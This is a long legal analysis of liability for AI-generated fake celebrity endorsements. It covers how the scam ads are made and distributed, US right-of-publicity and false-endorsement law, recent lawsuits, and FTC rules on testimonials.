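# Who is liable for fake celebrity endorsements made with generative AI

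## How a fake endorsement reaches the public and who takes part

A synthetic endorsement is an advertisement in which AI-generated video, images or voice make a real person appear to recommend something without that person's consent. The people copied include entertainers, business figures, politicians and doctors, and the ads often sell health products or investments. Sellers used famous names without permission to promote bad products long before generative AI. The new tools let them show the person moving and speaking in a recognisable voice, cheaply enough that one seller can run hundreds of versions.

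Three main parties could be liable for the harm: the advertiser who placed the ad, the platform that sold the space, and the developer of the model that produced the likeness. They act at different stages and know different things, so this section follows an ad from the first piece of footage to the charge on the buyer's card.

### From footage to payment

Fake endorsements usually start with public recordings of the celebrity. In early 2025, Engadget's *Facebook scammers want you to think Elon Musk can cure diabetes* identified scores of Facebook pages running ads in which Musk appeared to have found a "fridge trick" that reverses diabetes. Some of the ads laid AI-generated speech over real video of Musk from an onstage interview at the Conservative Political Action Conference and an appearance in the Oval Office. Fortune (2025) reported that, the same year, someone similarly changed the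 words in an interview the actress Jamie Lee Curtis had given to MSNBC.

The speech comes from a voice-cloning model, which learns what is distinctive about a speaker's voice from a short recording and reads any typed script in that voice. *The Deepfake Watchlist* (Ahmed, 2026) summarises an Australian news report that one cloning website holds more than two million voice models and needs ten seconds of audio. (Ahmed runs Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, and so has an interest in the problem looking large.) Another model can redraw the speaker's lips in existing footage to match the new words. Other tools build an avatar, a digital figure that says whatever the customer types. Fortune (2024) reported on a woman named Loiek, whose YouTube videos ended up in an avatar platform. A figure with her face then praised Russia's military on Chinese social media. Scammers had used the same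 platform to make Instagram ads.

Next, someone has to buy the ad space. The buyer need not be the product's maker, because many supplements sell through affiliates, marketers who earn a commission on each sale. The Musk ads led mostly to a supplement called Gluco Revive. Its own marketing promised only "blood support" and energy, and third parties also sold it on Amazon and Walmart's site. Engadget's reporting does not show whether the people who faked Musk's voice had any tie to the supplement's manufacturer.

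The name on an advertising account may not show who is behind the ad. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had sent cease-and-desist letters to eight former business partners over services that included renting out access to trusted accounts. On the same day it sued advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam. It alleged that one Brazilian group, Brites Corp, had used deepfakes of a prominent physician to sell health products that lacked regulatory approval, and had sold courses teaching the method. Drauzio Varella, an oncologist whom the group impersonated, criticized Meta despite the lawsuits. He told a Brazilian newspaper that its platforms were "partners in the fraud" because they earn money by spreading such videos, Arab News reported.

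The platform becomes involved when the advertiser uploads the clip and chooses an audience. Software checks the ad against the platform's rules and then delivers it. A critic quoted in the Miami Herald complained that Facebook's targeting tools let scammers single out adults aged 65 and older. The ads are cheap. One page in the Musk scheme, "Healthy Style", paid Meta between $300 and $399 for an ad that people saw 5,000 to 6,000 times, and at one point was running 177 versions of a similar ad. Another page paid $400 to $499 for 10,000 to 15,000 showings, which puts the two ads at roughly three to eight cents a showing. A related supplement cost $294 for a 180-day supply, so revenue from two orders would have covered either ad, not counting the cost of the pills.

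Larger operations spend similar amounts per ad. The Tech Transparency Project, in *Broken Promises*, counted 63 scam advertisers that together spent $49 million on more than 150,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, or about $330 an ad. The ads promoted government benefits that did not exist, and some used deepfakes of President Trump and Musk.

Review does catch many scam ads. Meta told the Miami Herald that it had removed more than 159 million in a year, 92 percent of them before anyone complained, but that count doesn't show how many got through. Many of the Musk ads disappeared within a day or two, so Ahmed goes too far in blaming a design that reviews ads only before they run. However, the pages behind the ads often stayed up, and several posted dozens of new ones soon afterwards. Meta took down two of the ads for lacking the disclaimer required for political advertising, although that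 was not the main problem with them.

Advertisers also hide where their ads lead. In what Meta calls cloaking, the linked website shows a harmless page to the review system and a different one to real users. In the Musk scheme, most links led to imitations of Fox News, CNN or Yahoo, where a video that could run 20 minutes or more played before any product appeared. Many of these videos used old clips of Barbara O'Neill, a naturopath barred from providing health services in Australia, with AI-generated audio. A single sale could therefore involve fakes of two people, one on Facebook and one on a website that Facebook did not run.

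The last step is the card payment, and the buyer may be charged more than the price shown on the screen. Meta alleged that the Vietnamese advertiser it sued took card details for discounted brand-name goods that never arrived and then added recurring charges. Getting money back is hard. One Gluco Revive customer mailed the bottles to the return address the supplier had given, and the postal service reported that the address did not exist.

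### The Mark Cuban ads

Fake endorsements have more than once featured Mark Cuban, an investor who appeared on the television programme *Shark Tank*. AARP's *‘Shark Tank’ Stars Say Scammers Use AI to Include Their Images* describes an earlier round of ads that seemed to show Cuban and fellow investor Lori Greiner holding jars of weight-loss gummies that neither had endorsed.

In August 2026 Cuban said on the podcast *Pivot* that Meta was still allowing ads in which an AI version of him sold fake diabetes cures to elderly people. He says buyers write to him every week to ask whether their cure will work. IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Blasts Facebook as 'Worst of the Worst' Over AI Scams* (2026) reported the complaint that month and gave the price of the supposed cure as $294, which older adults paid, according to da Costa's *Mark Cuban Accuses Facebook of Running AI Deepfake Scams*. *Mark Cuban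 Accuses Facebook of Allowing AI Deepfake Scams* (Puri, 2026) covered the complaint again in October. The 180-day supply in the Musk scheme a year and a half earlier had the same price, which could reflect a shared supplier, a copied sales page or coincidence.

Cuban says that Facebook knew, which is a more serious accusation than carelessness. In November, *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* (IBTimes UK, 2026) presented his accusation alongside internal Meta documents that Reuters had reviewed a year earlier. The documents compared the likely cost of regulatory fines with the revenue from scam ads. Meta disputes the revenue estimate. The documents are about scam advertising in general, and a company can know that many of its ads are fraudulent without knowing that a particular one is. Several of the legal claims against platforms depend on knowledge of the particular ad.

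### Two victims with different claims

A synthetic endorsement that leads to a sale injures both the buyer and the person copied. The person copied loses control of a name and face that may be worth a great deal, and takes some of the blame for the product. Curtis complained that the misuse "diminishes my opportunities to actually speak my truth". This injury occurs once the ad has run, whether or not anyone buys the product, and the claims that fit it concern the use of identity. Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, has brought such a claim against Meta under a state misappropriation law, over Facebook ads with fake endorsements of the cannabis extract CBD. In July 2026 he was still asking a federal court to let the claim go ahead, according to MediaPost's *Huckabee Continues To Battle Meta Over Fake CBD Ads* (2026).

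The buyer has lost money and may also have suffered harm to their health. The US Food and Drug Administration has warned that no dietary supplement treats or cures diabetes, and one Gluco Revive customer wrote that the product had raised their blood sugar. A buyer can sue for fraud or under consumer-protection statutes, but generally has to show that the deception caused the loss. A buyer cannot sue over the unauthorized use of the celebrity's face, because that right belongs to the celebrity. In September 2026, three Meta users who say that scammers cheated them sued the company over ads for fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

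A celebrity usually wants a court to have the ad removed and prevent new ones, while a defrauded buyer, who tends to discover the fraud after the ad has disappeared, wants a refund from someone who can pay.

### The legal terms

A *digital replica* is a realistic computer-generated voice or likeness that is readily identifiable as a particular person. *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (Protzmann, 2026) distinguishes it from a synthetic performer, an invented human figure that resembles nobody in particular. A synthetic performer can also mislead buyers, but there is no copied person to bring a claim.

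The *right of publicity* is a person's right under state law to control the commercial use of their name, voice and likeness, which requires their consent. The details differ by state. Protzmann notes that the right generally covers only commercial uses, but this limit matters little for advertisements. Copyright is a poor substitute because it generally does not protect a voice or face as such, and the broadcaster often owns the rights to an interview.

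*False endorsement* is a federal claim under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, that an advertisement misleads people about a person's approval or sponsorship. It concerns public confusion, whereas the right of publicity concerns taking an identity without permission. Because the claim protects commercial interests, the celebrity can bring it but a confused buyer cannot.

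*Platform immunity* comes from Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. The law does not protect the advertiser who supplied the ad. A platform can also lose protection for content it helped create, and much of the dispute over AI advertising tools is about what counts as helping to create content.

*Direct liability* is responsibility for one's own wrongful act, while *secondary liability* is responsibility for helping, inducing or profiting from someone else's. A claimant who relies on secondary liability must first prove the other person's wrong, then show a sufficient link between the defendant and that wrong, such as knowing assistance, or profit combined with the power to stop it. The seller of a fake endorsement is the obvious direct wrongdoer. Claims against platforms and developers can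 take either form.

In negligence law, a *duty of care* is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed this duty, breached it, and so caused the harm. Courts are often reluctant to find a duty to protect strangers from a third person's crime, which makes it difficult to sue the maker of a cloning tool for negligence.

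### An invented case and five answers

A hypothetical case illustrates these separate roles. Suppose a seller abroad wants to market a joint supplement in the United States. The seller takes 30 seconds of an American actor's voice from a television interview and uploads it to a commercial cloning tool. The developer's terms forbid copying people without their consent, but the developer doesn't require proof of consent. The seller lays the cloned voice over the interview footage, so that the actor appears to say the pills healed a bad knee, and buys ads on a large social platform to show the video.

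The platform offers its own AI ad-generation tool, which writes or designs versions of an advertiser's ad. The seller uploads the clip with one line of text, and the tool writes ten variants, several with the actor's name in the headline. The platform's review approves them, and nobody has complained yet. A viewer who trusts the actor clicks, orders pills that do nothing, and loses $400 in the first payment and later charges. By the time the actor hears of the ad, the seller has closed the account and the platform has kept the advertising fee.

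Lawyers, companies and campaigners hold five competing positions on who should be liable. Some think existing law against the advertiser is enough, because the seller chose the face, made the false claim and took the money. Others want a statute that protects likeness itself, and the US Copyright Office proposed a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas in 2024, according to Protzmann. Defenders of Section 230 would keep platforms protected from suits over ads that other people create, and Meta won the dismissal of one suit over fraudsters' ads in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). A fourth group wants platforms to share liability and sides with the Consumer Federation of America, which denies in a court case that Section 230 gives Meta "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over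 Scam Ads* (2026). The last group would place a duty of care on developers, who could require proof of consent before their tools copy anyone's voice.

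## The advertiser should answer: right-of-publicity and false-endorsement claims

People who think existing law is enough point out that advertisers were copying famous voices long before generative AI. In the 1980s, agencies hired singers to imitate stars who had refused to appear in commercials. The stars sued, and American courts worked out rules that depend on consent, for the right of publicity, and on confusion, for false endorsement, whatever technique the advertiser used. Celebrities often bring both claims at once, as the singer Ariana Grande did against the retailer Forever 21 in 2019, along with a copyright claim, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Ariana Grande Sues Forever 21, Asserting Right of Publicity*.

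### The right of publicity in California and New York

California has two versions of the claim, one statutory and one developed by judges. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344*, applies to anyone who "knowingly uses another's name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on goods or in advertising without prior consent. A claimant must prove the use, the defendant's knowledge, the lack of consent and a resulting injury. Courts also require a direct connection between the use and a commercial purpose, which is easy to show when the person appears in the ad itself.

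A successful claimant receives $750 or actual damages, whichever is greater. According to a California Assembly analysis, the violator also owes any profits from the use that the damages do not already reflect. For a star, actual damages usually start from the fee for a real endorsement. To recover profits, the claimant only has to prove the gross revenue attributable to the use, and the defendant must then prove any costs to deduct. Courts can add punitive damages, and the losing side pays the winner's legal fees. California amended the section in 2025 with a bill that concerned injunctions, which are court orders to stop the use, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB683* (2025).

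The $750 minimum does little for people whose endorsement has no market price. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company put an expert's name on 14,060 certificates of authenticity without his permission. The expert sought $750 for each certificate, more than $10 million, but a California appeals court allowed only a single payment of $750. By that reasoning, a seller who runs 177 versions of an ad does not owe 177 minimum payments.

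Section 3344 also exempts the owners of advertising media, such as newspapers and television stations, unless they knew the use was unauthorised. The legislature evidently expected the advertiser to be the usual defendant.

The common-law claim has similar elements: the defendant used the claimant's identity without consent, gained some advantage by it, and caused injury. It does not require knowledge. "Identity" also covers more than the five items in the statute, and that difference decided the cases on imitation.

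New York has no common-law right of publicity. New York Appellate Digest (2020) summarises a ruling in which a state appeals court let a person pursue statutory claims over an advertising campaign but held that the common-law claim should have failed. A right-of-publicity claim in New York therefore depends on sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law. Digital Media Law Project's *New York Right of Publicity Law* explains that section 50 makes the violation a misdemeanour and section 51 lets the injured person sue. The current section 51, on the New York State Senate's *Action for injunction and for damages* page, covers the use of a person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice" within the state for advertising or trade.

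New York is stricter with advertisers than California in two respects. Consent must be in writing, and the claimant can win an injunction and damages without proving that the defendant acted knowingly. The claimant must prove knowledge only to win exemplary damages, which punish the defendant. However, the claimant has one year to sue, rather than California's two, and a celebrity may not hear of a short-lived ad for months.

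### Imitated voices

In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, but her manager declined. The agency, which had permission to use the song, hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The commercial did not use Midler's name or picture. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that section 3344 didn't apply because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But it allowed Midler's common-law claim, ruling that an advertiser commits a wrong by deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000 against the agency.

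The Ninth Circuit confirmed the rule in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). A radio commercial for Doritos used a singer the agency had picked because he could imitate Tom Waits, a gravel-voiced songwriter who refused on principle to do commercials. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation of his voice, and the court upheld both. As the lawyers Cravens and Stott recount in *Who Owns an AI Celebrity?* (2026), the court also recognised a federal false-endorsement claim, because listeners could believe that Waits had performed in the ad or approved it. It struck out a further $100,000 awarded under that claim because the sum compensated him twice for one injury.

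In *White v. Samsung*, from the same year, the Ninth Circuit went further, holding that an advertiser can take someone's identity without using their name, face or voice. Samsung's ad showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a letter board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the game show on which Vanna White turned the letters. The court found the robot too crude to be White's "likeness" under section 3344 but let her common-law claim go to a jury, and she won $403,000. Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that the ruling gave celebrities control over anything that brought them to mind.

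A fake endorsement is far from that boundary. Samsung could argue that its ad was a joke about White and that nobody mistook the robot for her, but the seller of a fake cure needs viewers to believe that the celebrity is really speaking.

A cloned voice also meets the *Midler* test more easily than Hedwig's singing did. Midler had to rely on the agency's instructions to prove deliberate imitation, whereas a seller who uploads an actor's speech to a cloning tool can hardly claim the resemblance was accidental. It is less clear whether the clone counts as the actor's "voice" under section 3344. The software derived the sound from the actor's recordings, without another performer, but the actor never spoke the words. A court that followed *Midler* closely could therefore treat the clone as an imitation outside the statute, though the common-law claim would remain.

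The *Midler* court spoke of professional singers with distinctive voices, so its rule may not cover the doctors whom sellers of health products often impersonate, whose speaking voices may be neither distinctive nor widely known. This gap matters mostly for audio-only ads, because a video normally shows the doctor's face and gives the name. The three decisions are also federal courts' readings of California law, which other states need not follow. New York courts have had to fit imitation into the words of their state's statute. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), a judge treated a photograph of a Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis lookalike as a "portrait or picture" of Onassis herself.

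Free speech is the usual defence to right-of-publicity claims. California courts ask whether the celebrity's likeness is raw material for a new work or, in the words of the leading case, its "sum and substance". Satire and commentary often pass this test. An ad in which a realistic copy of an actor recommends pills adds only a sales message to the likeness. Cravens and Stott regard false endorsements as the clearest legal risk among the uses they discuss, and warn that an "AI-generated" label "is not a license". A prominent label might weaken a false-endorsement claim by keeping viewers from being misled, but a right-of-publicity claim does not require anyone to be misled.

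### False endorsement under the Lanham Act

Under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, anyone who uses a name, symbol or false statement in commerce in connection with goods or services is liable if the use is likely to cause confusion about another person's sponsorship or approval. The celebrity does not need a registered trademark, because courts treat a well-known identity as something like a brand.

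The federal false-endorsement claim lets celebrities sue in federal court and applies nationwide, so it helps those in states with weak publicity laws. The court can order the ad to stop and award the defendant's profits, the celebrity's losses (up to three times the proven amount) and, in exceptional cases, legal fees. It cannot award punitive damages.

The Supreme Court made the profits harder to collect in 2025, when it held in *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* that a "defendant's profits" are those of the company sued, not those of its affiliates. A supplement seller who takes payment through a separate shell company could then show almost no profit, unless the celebrity also sues the shell or persuades the court to disregard the separation.

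A cheated customer cannot sue under the statute, although its text allows a suit by anyone who believes the conduct is likely to damage them. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court required claimants to show an injury to a commercial interest in reputation or sales. They must also show that the deception was the proximate cause, meaning that the harm followed closely enough from it. Lexmark, a printer maker, had allegedly told customers that refilling certain toner cartridges was illegal. The Court let Static Control sue because it sold chips to the companies that refilled them and met both conditions.

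The Court explained that a consumer who buys a disappointing product has lost money but has no commercial interest of the kind Congress meant to protect. *Lexmark* concerned false advertising, a different claim under section 43(a), but the Court took its first condition from a statement of purpose that covers the whole Act. An actor who earns money from endorsements meets both conditions. The viewer who bought the pills fails the first and has to rely on state law.

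### The supplement ad under both claims

In the hypothetical of the foreign seller who faked an actor's praise for joint pills, the California claims are straightforward. The ad uses the actor's name in its headlines and moving image in its video, so section 3344 applies even if a court decides that a cloned voice does not count as a "voice". The seller knew whose face it was and had no consent. The actor lost an endorsement fee and perhaps some public reputation. In New York, the actor would rely on section 51 if the ad reached viewers there.

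For the federal claim, a court would probably use the factors from *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001). The clothing company's catalogue included a photograph of surfers at a 1965 championship, with their names, and the company sold shirts like the ones they wore. The surfers sued, and the Ninth Circuit sent their case to trial. The court adapted the eight factors used to compare competing trademarks, treating the celebrity's persona as the mark.

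| *Downing* factor | The supplement ad |
|---|---|
| How well the intended customers know the celebrity | Favours the actor, if the targeted viewers know the face |
| How closely the celebrity's fame relates to the product | Favours the seller, since acting has little to do with joint pills |
| How similar the likeness is to the real person | Strongly favours the actor, because the footage is real and the voice comes from a recording |
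| Evidence of actual confusion | Favours the actor, if buyers testify that they believed the endorsement |
| Marketing channels | Favours the actor, because celebrities post real paid endorsements on the same platforms |
| How much care buyers take | Uncertain: people may think hard about their health but order quickly from an ad |
| The defendant's intent in choosing the celebrity | Strongly favours the actor |
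| Likelihood that either side will expand its product lines | Little weight |

Courts use the list as a guide and do not simply add up the results. Here the similarity and the intent would probably decide the case. The surfers had a harder case, because a reader could have taken the old photograph as decoration, while the actor in the supplement ad appears to say that the pills work.

The viewer who lost $400 is mainly a witness in this lawsuit. Suppose 2,000 people each paid that amount, so the seller took in $800,000. The actor would need to prove only that revenue and its connection to the ad, and the seller would have to prove any deductions. Any award would go to the actor, and neither claim requires the actor to share it with the buyers.

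### Registering a voice as a trademark

Some celebrities have also sought trademark registrations to supplement these claims. In April 2026, Taylor Swift's company applied to register recordings of the spoken phrases "Hey, it's Taylor" and "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" for certain entertainment services. The actor Matthew McConaughey has registered several voice and motion clips, including his "alright, alright, alright". Cravens and Stott point out that neither celebrity has registered a voice or face itself.

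Trademark law protects signs that identify the source of goods or services, and a recognisable voice does not necessarily do that. A New York federal court dismissed two voice actors' trademark claims against an AI company that had allegedly sold clones of their voices, finding that they had not adequately alleged that their voices worked as marks. Registering one sign also does not protect the rest of a persona. Babe Ruth's daughters had registered the words "Babe Ruth", but in *Pirone v. MacMillan* (1990) a federal appeals court held that this did not let them stop a publisher from printing photographs of the baseball player in a calendar.

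Registering a mark makes it easier to prove, anywhere in the country, that the mark is valid and who owns it. Registration would help Swift against someone who opened a fake ad for related services with one of her phrases, or something confusingly close. It would help much less against a seller of diabetes pills whose clone of Swift never says "Hey, it's Taylor", because the pills are not entertainment services and section 43(a) already covers false endorsement without registration. The special damages for counterfeit marks, up to $2 million for each mark, apply only to the kinds of goods or services named in the registration. The filings look more useful against fake Swift songs and appearances than against fake endorsements.

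### Recent suits against advertisers

In the most prominent recent case, the basketball player LeBron James sued PlayVision, a California company, on November 17, 2026, over a sports-betting research app named "Bron", which is also his nickname. The Akron Legal News reported that the company's marketing showed an AI-generated double of James browsing the app in a locker room, with his voice, tattoos and jersey number. He alleges that PlayVision violated his publicity rights and trademarks, and wants an injunction, the company's earnings, the market value of his name, and punitive damages.

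James's lawyers chose facts that bear directly on damages. He is usually paid tens of millions of dollars for an endorsement, and he has an exclusive agreement with Polymarket, a prediction market. The ad also appeared to show him considering bets on NBA games, which the league's rules prohibit, so the complaint alleges harm to his reputation as well as the lost fee. The suit names PlayVision's two founders as well as the company, according to Inquisitr's *LeBron James sues Bron over 'willful, bad-faith tactic' using his AI likeness* (2026). PlayVision took the ad off its own accounts after a letter from his lawyers, but reposts by other people, which had helped the ad reach about a million views, stayed up.

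In other cases the claimant had worked for the advertiser. Molly Tranchin, an influencer with 400,000 followers, sued the underwear company EBY in a California federal court on June 9, 2026. Casady (2026) reported in *Dallas Influencer Sues Over Apparel Company’s Deepfake, Partially Nude Instagram Post* that she had been a paid ambassador for EBY since May 2024. She alleges that the company took content she had supplied and posted an AI-altered version that appeared to show her breasts through a sheer bra. EBY could publish directly through her Instagram account, so followers saw the video as if she had posted it.

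Tranchin's claims include the right of publicity, California's statute on sexually explicit deepfakes, defamation, breach of contract and copyright infringement, according to The Fashion Law's *What Happens When a Brand Uses AI to “Alter” Influencer Content?* (2026). She wants damages and an order that EBY delete every copy. Reports of the complaint do not mention a Lanham Act claim, which would have been awkward because Tranchin did endorse EBY. She objects to what the company made her appear to do, so the main dispute will probably be over the scope of her consent. No ruling or settlement had emerged by early December 2026.

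The fashion model Francheska Pujols raises a similar question in a New York state court. According to Loeb & Loeb's *When Does an AI Alteration Become a New Depiction?* (2026), she alleges that the retailer Rainbow USA had a licence for particular photographs and videos and used AI to make images that went beyond it. Caldwell's *Nigerian model files lawsuit against suit company that used AI to 'whitewash'* (2026) reports that a Nigerian-Australian model has sued a suit company for allegedly using AI to "whitewash" him in its ads. A publicity claim would be harder on those facts, because the claimant has to be identifiable and the alleged alteration made him look less like himself.

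These complaints show that lawyers can fit AI ads into existing claims fairly easily, although none has yet tested the theory at trial. The claimants also knew whom to sue. EBY had a contract with Tranchin, and PlayVision's chief executive discussed the dispute on social media. Mike Huckabee, whose face appeared in ads for CBD products, sued Meta rather than the advertiser.

### When the seller is anonymous or abroad

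The main objection to relying on the advertiser is that the worst advertisers are hard to find and even harder to collect damages from. Arnwine (2025), in *When Deepfakes Make Celebrities a Dime a Dozen*, calls the right of publicity "the best ill-fitting tort available" and cites earlier scholarship on the difficulty of identifying deepfake makers and bringing them before a court.

A celebrity can begin by suing an unnamed "John Doe" and asking the court for permission to subpoena the platform's account and payment records. Those records may lead only to someone who rented out a trusted account. Meta already had its own records when it sued advertisers in Brazil, China and Vietnam, but a celebrity has to go to court to get such records.

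The next step is service of process, the formal delivery of the lawsuit to the defendant. In most major foreign economies, a government office delivers the papers under the Hague Service Convention, which often takes months. The convention does not apply if the defendant's address is unknown, and a federal judge can then authorise another method. In *Rio Properties v. Rio International Interlink* (2002), the Ninth Circuit approved email service on an online gambling company in Costa Rica. Judges disagree about whether email service is allowed when the defendant has a known address in China, which has objected to service by post.

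The court also needs jurisdiction over the defendant. Arnwine favours using a defendant's physical location to decide where a case about online conduct belongs, which would help the actor sue an American seller but send him or her abroad to sue a foreign one. Under existing law, however, a foreign seller who aims ads at Americans and ships pills to them has probably done enough to face suit in the United States. For federal claims, a procedural rule lets the court consider the seller's contacts with the whole country when no single state would have jurisdiction, which is another reason to include the Lanham Act claim.

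That claim has a territorial limit. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, won about $96 million from foreign companies that had sold copies under its brand, mostly in Europe. In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), the Supreme Court set the award aside, holding that the relevant parts of the Lanham Act, including section 43(a), cover only infringing uses in commerce that take place in the United States. Four justices agreed with the result but preferred a test based on where consumers were likely to be confused, which would have covered some foreign conduct.

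The supplement ad looks like a domestic use, which *Abitron* leaves within the reach of the Lanham Act. The seller made the video abroad but showed it to Americans to sell goods delivered in America. The majority did not explain how to locate a use on the internet. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson suggested in a separate opinion that a use happens where the mark identifies the source of the goods to customers, which here would be the United States. The ruling does exclude ads shown only overseas. If the seller ran the same video in Australia, the actor could not use the Lanham Act to claim the Australian profits.

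Sellers often ignore a lawsuit after being served. The court can then enter a default judgment, accepting the factual allegations about liability as true. The actor still has to prove the amount of damages, and can use past endorsement contracts to establish a fee. The seller's profits are harder to prove when the seller has the only sales records and does not appear in court.

To collect a judgment through an American court, the actor has to find assets of the seller that the court can reach. Trademark owners who sue overseas sellers of counterfeits, especially in Chicago's federal court, often persuade a judge to freeze the sellers' marketplace accounts before the sellers know about the case, though some judges there have criticised the practice. An actor could try to freeze the supplement seller's money at its American payment processor in the same way. The Supreme Court does not allow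 federal courts to freeze assets merely to secure ordinary damages, but lower courts have allowed it for claims to a defendant's profits under the Lanham Act. The processor has to receive the order before the seller moves the money. To collect from assets abroad, the actor would have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment under its own law.

A default judgment also does not guarantee that the ad comes down. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a default judgment against the author of a defamatory review, along with an order that Yelp remove the review. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the order against Yelp, and three of the four justices in the majority relied on Section 230.

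Defenders of advertiser liability can reply that a foreign seller often has help in the United States, such as an affiliate, an advertising agency or the supplement's manufacturer. Midler, for example, collected from an agency. An affiliate who commissioned the fake is an ordinary defendant under either claim. A manufacturer is harder to hold liable if its affiliates faked the endorsement without its knowledge. Section 3344 requires a knowing use, and under the other claims the actor would have to show that the affiliate acted on the manufacturer's behalf or that the manufacturer otherwise took part.

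## The advertiser should answer: advertising rules and public enforcement

A government agency can act against a synthetic endorsement even if the celebrity makes no claim. Advertising law protects the audience, so the agency has to show that the ad misled people, regardless of who controls the rights to the celebrity's face. Public enforcement also helps with two weaknesses of private lawsuits, because agencies can demand records before they know whom to sue and can recover money for buyers.

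The main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive practices in most industries. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and prosecutors can charge a seller with fraud.

### Section 5 and the Endorsement Guides

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Daniels's *FTC Regulations on AI Promotional Advertising of Live Events* sets out the agency's 1983 test for deception. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, to their detriment. In practice, detriment means that the claim could affect what they buy. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

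The supplement ad falsely claims that the actor recommends the pills and that they healed a bad knee. Both claims would matter to a buyer. The FTC also expects advertisers to have scientific evidence for a health claim before they make it, so it could win a case on the knee claim alone, even if the seller had hired the real actor.

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), or Endorsement Guides, explain how the agency applies section 5 to endorsements. An endorsement is any advertising message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The message doesn't have to include words. In one example, a television ad for golf balls shows a famous golfer silently practising drives, and the FTC treats the video as an endorsement. A silent AI video of a celebrity taking a pill would presumably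 count too.

The FTC wrote the Guides with real endorsements in mind, but several provisions also fit fake ones. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion. An advertiser can use a celebrity's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe that the celebrity still holds the view, and an advertiser that invented the view never had such a reason. The advertiser can also be liable when the endorser is not, which fits a case where the celebrity said nothing. However, the Guides are only the FTC's interpretation of the law, so to win a case the agency must still prove that the ad violated section 5.

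Lawyers disagree about whether an "AI-generated" label would help the advertiser. Daniels, who writes about concert promoters, argues that a promoter who posts an AI video of an artist needs a clear label to avoid deceiving fans. Protzmann, a lawyer at the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, says such a label would not be enough if the celebrity never endorsed the product. The artist in Daniels's example really is going to perform, so a label corrects the only false impression. The actor in Protzmann's example has no connection with the joint pills, so a label would tell viewers how the seller made the video but not that the recommendation is false.

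A New York law that took effect on June 9, 2026 requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers conspicuously. An honest company that uses an invented spokeswoman must therefore label her, but the law does not cover digital replicas such as the fake actor.

### The limits on refunds under section 5

Section 5 is broad, but the FTC has trouble getting money under it. For decades the agency went straight to federal court to seek refunds. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the provision the agency had used, allows injunctions but not refunds. The decision undid an order of about $1.27 billion against a payday-lending business.

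When a seller has broken only section 5, the FTC now has to take a longer route to recover money, as DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) describes. The agency must first win a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then file a second case in federal court. There it must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC could easily show this about a seller of fake endorsements, but the seller might have spent the money by then. The FTC also cannot collect civil penalties, which are fines payable to the government, for a first violation of section 5 alone.

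The agency has more power when a seller breaks one of its trade regulation rules, which ban specific practices. It can then sue for refunds directly in federal court. It can also seek civil penalties if the seller had the required knowledge. The law firm Perkins Coie (2024) described this authority as particularly important after *AMG*. Two rules that took effect in 2024 are relevant to fake celebrity endorsements.

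### The Testimonials Rule

The FTC's Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials took effect on October 21, 2024. It covers customer reviews and "celebrity testimonials", meaning advertising messages that consumers are likely to take as a well-known person's own opinion or experience. A trade association asked the FTC to exclude ads that merely show a celebrity's likeness. The agency refused, explaining in the Federal Register (2024) that a picture alone can imply that the celebrity likes the product.

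Section 465.2(a) of the rule forbids a business from writing, creating or selling a fake testimonial, whether or not it knew the testimonial was fake. Section 465.2(b) separately forbids a business from spreading a testimonial about its own product, or causing someone else to spread it, if the business "knew or should have known" that the testimonial was materially false. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a testimonial can be false about whether the person exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did.

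A fake celebrity endorsement fits this list slightly awkwardly. The celebrity exists, so the falsehood has to concern use or experience. "These pills healed my knee" clearly qualifies, but "I love this company" may not, because FTC staff have said that the rule does not cover a testimonialist who merely misstates an opinion. The same guidance says that using a celebrity avatar without permission to praise a product violates the rule if reasonable consumers would think that the celebrity really gave the testimonial. The staff evidently consider a fabricated testimonial worse than an insincere one. Their guidance does not bind a court, though, and a careful seller could script the clone to offer only vague praise, although Section 5 would still apply.

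The rule protects doctors and other lesser-known victims better than *Midler* does. Anyone who has appeared in the news counts as well known, and whether a victim is well known hardly matters because the same bans cover testimonials by ordinary consumers.

The rule's exemption for services that merely host content covers only consumer reviews. A retailer that lets customers post reviews on its site does not have to screen them, and it is not liable for fake ones that it did not write or buy. A company that puts a testimonial on its own website is using it as advertising, according to the staff, and can be liable if the testimonial is false.

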